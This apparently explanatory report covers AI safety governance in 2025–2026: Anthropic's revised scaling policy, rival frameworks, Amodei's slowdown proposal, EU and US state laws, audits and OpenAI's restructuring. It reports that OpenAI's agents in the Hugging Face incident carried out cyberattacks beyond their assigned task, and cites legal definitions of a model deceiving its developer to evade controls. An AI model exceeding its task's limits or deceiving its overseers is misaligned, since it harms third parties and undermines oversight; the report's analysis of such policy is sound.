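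Anthropic softened the change a little in later revisions. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and in the July text it "would strongly consider pausing". Outsiders cannot check this clause either. A second revision in April was more substantial because it gave the Trust power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic had to get an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out information important for judging the risk.

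### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three practical reasons for the rewrite. The first was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them is not enough to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

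Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to drop a pause, since Anthropic's old policy already required it to assume the worst when tests were unclear. Anthropic's point was that an ambiguous result would not convince governments and other companies to act, as it had hoped a crossed threshold would.

The second reason was that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little federal progress on safety. The third was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that Level 5, RAND's highest security standard, is "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the minimum security that Anthropic's old policy required at its top threshold corresponds to Level 4, though Anthropic had warned that it might need more.

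In Williams and Freund's summary, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it means expensive safeguards or a pause.

The harshest criticism was about trust. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Defenders can point to the footnote, but Williams and Freund note that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

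They also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in breach of a pause commitment would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. If Anthropic instead concluded in a Risk Report that the danger was too high, and then justified the release anyway, the effect would not be the same. They also worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they compare to "grading its own homework". Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, regardless of what its competitors did.

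Even so, Williams and Freund came to favour the new policy. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, Anthropic would eventually have used the old policy's escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

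That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it does not fully remove the bad incentive. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The new policy is better than a footnote because it obliges Anthropic to make that argument in public and get the approval of the board and the Trust.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

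Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July 2026, the AI Safety Index's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, Axios reported.

METR recorded what the three companies' frameworks contained in December 2025. OpenAI would not release a model with High capabilities until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for Critical capabilities it also required safeguards during development. Meta would "stop development" if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger. Google DeepMind defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and set conditions for halting release and development. Under OpenAI's and Meta's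 wording, each company judges for itself whether it has reduced the danger enough.

The reviewers' finding, as Axios reports it, groups companies that softened a commitment with those that dropped one, so it does not show that all four went as far as Anthropic. It is also weak evidence that the others copied Anthropic, because Stelling and colleagues had already found in December 2025, two months before the rewrite, that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Competitive pressure, which all of them face, could also explain these changes.

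### Would pausing alone help?

Anthropic's central argument in version 3.0 is that if several companies are close to building models that could cause a catastrophe, a pause by one of them removes only its own share of the risk. The others would continue, and those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The company that paused would fall behind and could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

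The strength of the argument depends on the company's position. If a company in the middle of the field paused, the total danger might hardly change. But the leader's newest model may be the most dangerous in existence, and a pause would then remove a risk that no competitor was creating. Anthropic partly accepts this, which is why it still promises to delay when it is ahead. However, a model's lead often lasts only weeks, so the conditions for a delay may rarely be met in time to matter.

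The argument also assumes that competitors would ignore a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, because it would have been so expensive. They think it might have moved others to act, though nobody can test this without pausing.

Every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each compare the danger they add with that from the other four, all five can conclude that their own contribution is small and carry on. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

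### What a conditional promise is worth

A promise is useful to outsiders if it helps them predict what a company will do when keeping its word is hard. An engineer choosing an employer on safety grounds needs to know this, and so does a competitor deciding whether to slow down as well. They can learn very little from Anthropic's remaining promise, because it depends on what rivals are doing, and Anthropic judges that from information outsiders can't see. If every developer made its promise conditional on its rivals like this, they could all continue development without breaking a promise.

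Conditional promises can still work if each side can see whether the other has met the condition. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can stop together without either falling behind. Anthropic has made a roughly similar promise. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their safeguards or delay until it can. But the promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that case, and Anthropic would have to judge their safeguards on its "best efforts". Independent inspectors inside each company could make these conditions much easier to check.

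### Amodei's call to slow everyone down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan that began with inspectors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that spending more on safety was no longer enough: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

Amodei changed his mind partly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could speed up progress further, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents of this kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce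 the risk, if developers used the time to make them safer.

Under his three-step plan, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The slowdown itself depends on other companies and governments, as Anthropic had argued in February. The article also describes Anthropic's policy as one of safeguards that "must be introduced" when models reach set thresholds, which fits the 2025 version better than the one then in force, so a reader could easily have missed that the policy had changed.

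The plan partly addresses the complaint that no one can check Anthropic's promises. The evaluators would verify whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, and Amodei expected voluntary standards to work better with evaluators in place. He accepted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He also wanted to keep restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States.

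Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk supported the proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from release. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Governments did not support the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Some readers took it for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

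Without the two governments, the second and third steps are unlikely to succeed. In November, Amodei (2026) discussed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

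## The EU code of practice and American state laws

The European Union and three American states had already made several voluntary practices legally mandatory by November 2026, when Amodei raised the possibility of requiring developers to hold back a model. Their laws mostly require a developer to write and follow a safety framework, publish information about new models and report serious incidents. None of them sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

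### The EU's rules and its code

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, a company that offers one must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", the potential for large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The company must test the model (including by attacking it as an adversary would), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

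The Act leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show compliance in some other way.

The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. For each new model, it has to consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimates how likely and severe each one is and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable under its own criteria. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining the decision. Independent outsiders must evaluate the model too, unless it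 is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

This comes closer to a pause commitment than anything in the American laws, although the company sets the limit itself. The public sees little of the process because signatories send their frameworks and reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. That may be why Mistral, which signed the code, still had no public framework when the AI Safety Index's researchers checked in June 2026.

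### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but said that other parts were harmful to innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. Google signed the code, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Anthropic, by contrast, said that the code served transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported.

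Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to its safety practices. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of the code. A year later, xAI got an F overall in the AI Safety Index, while Meta ranked fourth of nine.

### Three state laws on one template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

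A large developer must publish a framework on ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models it uses only internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved, which it can do in a system card. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

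SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks it, whereas previously outsiders could do little more than complain. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

The company still writes its own framework and can weaken it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state cannot refuse the change. The penalty gives companies a reason to word their promises vaguely. They can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so the state may not be able to enforce the promises in that policy.

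The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality, which takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
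- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, would count only if it met the last definition. That definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a responsible manager. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

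The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these definitions and duties, but not the whistleblower protections. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will keep a register of large developers and their main owners, and can issue further rules. The developers will share the office's costs.

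New York's law was originally stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended version cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers also removed an audit requirement from the original bill.

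Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares the four sets of rules. Its details for Illinois follow the version that the state Senate passed.

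| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Framework goes to the AI Office; public summary only where needed | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
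| Whistleblower protection | EU whistleblower directive; code also bars retaliation | Ban on retaliation, anonymous channel | None in this act | Ban on retaliation, anonymous channel |
| Outside audit | Independent model evaluations, with exceptions | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

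### Would a fine change a decision?

The EU's maximum fine depends on the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so its maximum would be:

0.03 × $4.6 billion = $138 million

The €15 million minimum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Anthropic, $138 million was about eleven days' revenue, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation was about two hours' revenue.

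Suppose a company of this size is considering releasing a model before it finishes the risk assessment, and waiting would cost it a tenth of its revenue, or about $1.3 million a day. If the maximum EU fine were certain, waiting would cost less than the fine for up to about 110 days. If the chance of that fine were one in ten, waiting would cost less than the expected fine for up to 11 days. A certain $1 million penalty in California would be less than the cost of one day's delay.

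The EU fine is therefore probably large enough to make a company finish its reports, which takes days or weeks of work. It is much less likely to make a company delay a valuable model for half a year. The fine is also based on the previous year's turnover, so if a company's revenue triples in a year, a 3% fine is only 1% of its current turnover.

The Commission also has stronger powers than fines. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Several months without European customers could cost a company far more than $138 million. The state laws contain no comparable power. New York forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

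The American penalties may still matter indirectly, because a finding that a company misled the public about its safety practices could encourage investors to sue and customers to leave. The laws work best for inexpensive duties, such as publishing a report on time, because even a small penalty and some bad publicity outweigh what a company would save by skipping the duty.

### What an audit can establish

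Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

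The audit mainly checks whether the company follows its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. For each risk, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, models used only internally and how managers make safety decisions. They would need access to the insides of models, training records, internal documents and staff.

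The proposal ranks audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence they justify. The best current practice reaches AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's word and cover the whole organisation. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Unless methods improve quickly, the reliability of a clean report in 2028 will depend partly on the company's honesty, even if the auditor is good.

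Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. An annual audit suits matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. For the rest, they recommend automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

Some of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test AI models and could gain business from an audit requirement. But they also list many problems with audits and admit that the two highest levels are out of reach, which does not help to sell audits.

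### Certificates, embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Two California bills take other approaches. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would reward companies for outside checks without requiring them. Private bodies approved by the attorney general could certify a model, which would give its developer a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This is a strong incentive, but it also encourages developers to seek the most lenient certifier, so much would depend on how strictly the attorney general supervised these bodies. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them.

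Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could see much more than an annual auditor. They could raise concerns before a developer releases a model, and their findings would have less time to go out of date.

No law in the table requires an embedded evaluator, so companies can decide whom to admit, what to show them and when to end the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. An evaluator who wants to stay may hesitate to publish bad news. Legislators could reduce this problem by guaranteeing access and the right to publish. Embedded evaluation would then complement annual audits, with evaluators following the models and auditors checking the company's decisions and records.

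The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, also relies on goodwill. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed this "statement of principles" with President Trump and promised "robust internal controls". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

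On paper, these companies have accepted audits across the country, while Illinois requires them only in one state and from 2028. But nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that never appointed an auditor would face no penalty. The accord may still help supporters of a federal audit law, because companies that have publicly agreed to audits will find it harder to argue that audits are impossible.

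### Objections to the new duties

The technology industry's main argument against state AI laws is cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, including that companies would adopt AI faster, which accounts for about $561 billion of the total in extra tax revenue. It covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025 by CCIA's count, so it is of little use for judging the cost of three laws for the largest developers.

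Matt Schruers, who heads the group, also argued that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern is reasonable for laws on chatbots or age checks, but it hardly applies to frontier safety laws, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Companies that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can usually also pay for a compliance team.

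Lawyers disagree about how far the state laws conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, gives the example of reporting deadlines, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead finds that the three laws follow a common model. OpenAI seems to agree. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it has endorsed that model as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

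The texts of the three state laws support OpenAI's view. They define frontier models, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in nearly the same words. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, meets the deadlines in all three states. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy the other two. Laws conflict when one forbids what another requires. Schruers's example was online safety, where some laws require age checks but restrict the data that companies need for them. However, New York's office could create differences later by issuing its own rules, and more states may pass their own versions.

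Box-ticking is a more serious problem for audits. Schruers asked what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, and suggested using those of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. But an auditor with a fixed checklist may miss whatever is new about the latest model. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want auditors to choose their own methods and measures instead of just confirming the company's. They also propose a body, absent from SB 315, that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

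The Illinois rules prevent a company from paying for a favourable result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. An auditor that wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to be lenient. Utah legislators are considering the same problem, according to state representative Doug Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce a frontier safety bill there.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and alternative ways to pay for audits. One option is to extend New York's funding model, under which large developers will each pay a share of the cost of the regulator's office. If they paid for audits the same way and the office assigned the auditors, no auditor would depend on the company it was checking for its contract.

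### Enforcement and the federal government

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. In the United States, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports on a public dispute over SB 53 in September 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing Astra without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. The group could not take this to court itself, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

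Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. These grounds are much older than SB 53 and not specific to AI, so states can act against a developer even where the new laws are too narrow or their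 penalties too small.

Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless the company accepted third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an injunction would threaten a developer more than any penalty in the state safety laws.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but Congress had not passed a statute to do so by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July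 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

Congress can override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws, but narrower proposals followed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the central subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Fiefia objected to the length of the preemption, saying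 "three years is a lifetime in AI."

The bill changed after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan proposed that federal law set only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she was also adding audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors of both parties propose that Washington oversee national and international risks while the states regulate how people use AI.

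The governors' plan would not necessarily protect the frontier safety laws, because catastrophic risks cross state borders. Fiefia himself wanted to leave those risks to the federal government. A federal minimum would protect these laws better, but someone would have to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter, which is not always obvious. For example, a state might require faster incident reports while the federal law required more thorough audits.

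At a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. New York's law will therefore almost certainly take effect on schedule in January 2027. Illinois's first audits are less certain because Congress has until January 2028 to override the requirement.

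## OpenAI's change of corporate form

Officials in California and Delaware have also influenced a frontier developer through charity law, which is much older. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so when it planned a new structure in 2024, the two states' attorneys general, who supervise nonprofits, could have challenged the change in court. They negotiated with OpenAI for more than a year over who would control the company.

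### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to research artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise billions of dollars for computing. The nonprofit's board controlled that arm, and investors' profits were capped, which made it harder to raise money, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

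In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. It had the legal power to do so, and no shareholder could outvote it. But most employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board could remove the chief executive, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff. Microsoft had no vote either, but its offer to hire the staff made their threat to quit much more credible. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal rights.

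The board may have had some power even though its dismissal of the chief executive failed. A board can probably delay a single product more easily than it can remove a popular chief executive, because few employees would resign over a delay.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the change. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating, and his office reminded OpenAI that its founding documents "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to a charitable purpose.

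OpenAI changed the plan in 2025, after talks with both offices, to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, with no cap on investors' profits.

The foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). That values the whole company at $500 billion. The training company AI CERTs puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, which leaves about 47% for employees and other investors.

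Microsoft owned slightly more of OpenAI than the foundation did, but the foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the holder of these shares alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or weaken the Class N rights. It also needs approval to issue most new shares that would carry a vote on directors.

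The foundation can therefore sink well below 26% and keep control. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, which brought its valuation to $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to:

26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 = 22.3%

Its right to appoint the directors did not change. Only the foundation's own board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

Microsoft also has influence as a supplier. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first.

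### The conditions on safety

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal. Her conditions largely match those in the California agreement, and the main ones on safety are these:

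- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It oversees how the company develops and releases models, and a contract must give it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
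- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the foundation's board.
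- The company must give the foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. It must also give notice of material changes to the committee's powers. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

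The first condition is unusual for a public benefit corporation. On other matters, OpenAI's directors still weigh the mission against shareholders' interests.

The notice rules protect OpenAI's structure, but they do not require the company to warn either state before a risky release or to report a safety incident. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations. Notice of a change of control gives California three weeks to examine the plan and, if necessary, go to court, but it does not give the state a veto.

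### Who could stop a release?

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that its tests place just below a danger threshold, so its safety framework permits release. Some researchers at the company suspect the tests missed something and ask for another month. Waiting would cost $400 million in sales, and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

Altman could hold the model back himself. If he wanted to go ahead, the Safety and Security Committee could withhold its approval or order a halt, even though the model was below the threshold. The company's directors could also stop the release. Both the committee and the directors would have to ignore the $400 million in lost sales.

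The foundation's board could replace those directors if they defied the committee. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, so most of them would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

Microsoft and the other shareholders could not block or force the release by voting, because they do not elect the directors, but they could refuse to invest more. The attorneys general have no right to approve releases. If OpenAI ignored an order from the committee, Bonta could ask a San Francisco court to enforce the agreement, but the model might be public long before the court ruled.

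The committee is therefore the strongest check, but only if someone tells it about the researchers' doubts and the question counts as one of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase.

The duty to consider only the mission might not lead directors to delay a release. A director could sincerely believe that humanity would be better off if OpenAI released its model before a less careful competitor did. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it withdrew its promise to pause. The duty stops directors from citing profit as a reason to release, but a director who cared mainly about profit could cite the competitor instead.

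### Objections to the new structure

Critics of the original plan argued that it would set a dangerous precedent by letting start-ups enjoy the tax advantages of a nonprofit and then become ordinary companies once they were likely to make money. Meta, a competitor, made much the same argument in a letter to Bonta in December 2024.

Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned Bonta. In its reply to him that May, OpenAI (2025) said that it was complying with the law and would continue to do so, and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

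The revised plan addressed some of the criticism. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain's letters, saw two positives in the final deal: the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions, and the committee's power to halt releases. The coalition still regarded the restructuring as "a major loss for the public".

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports his point. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, praised the new structure and acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with California and Delaware. Route Fifty reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked how it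 would preserve the foundation's independence.

Critics also worry about the directors' business interests. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the foundation's ten directors in September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Two directors who joined in July run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

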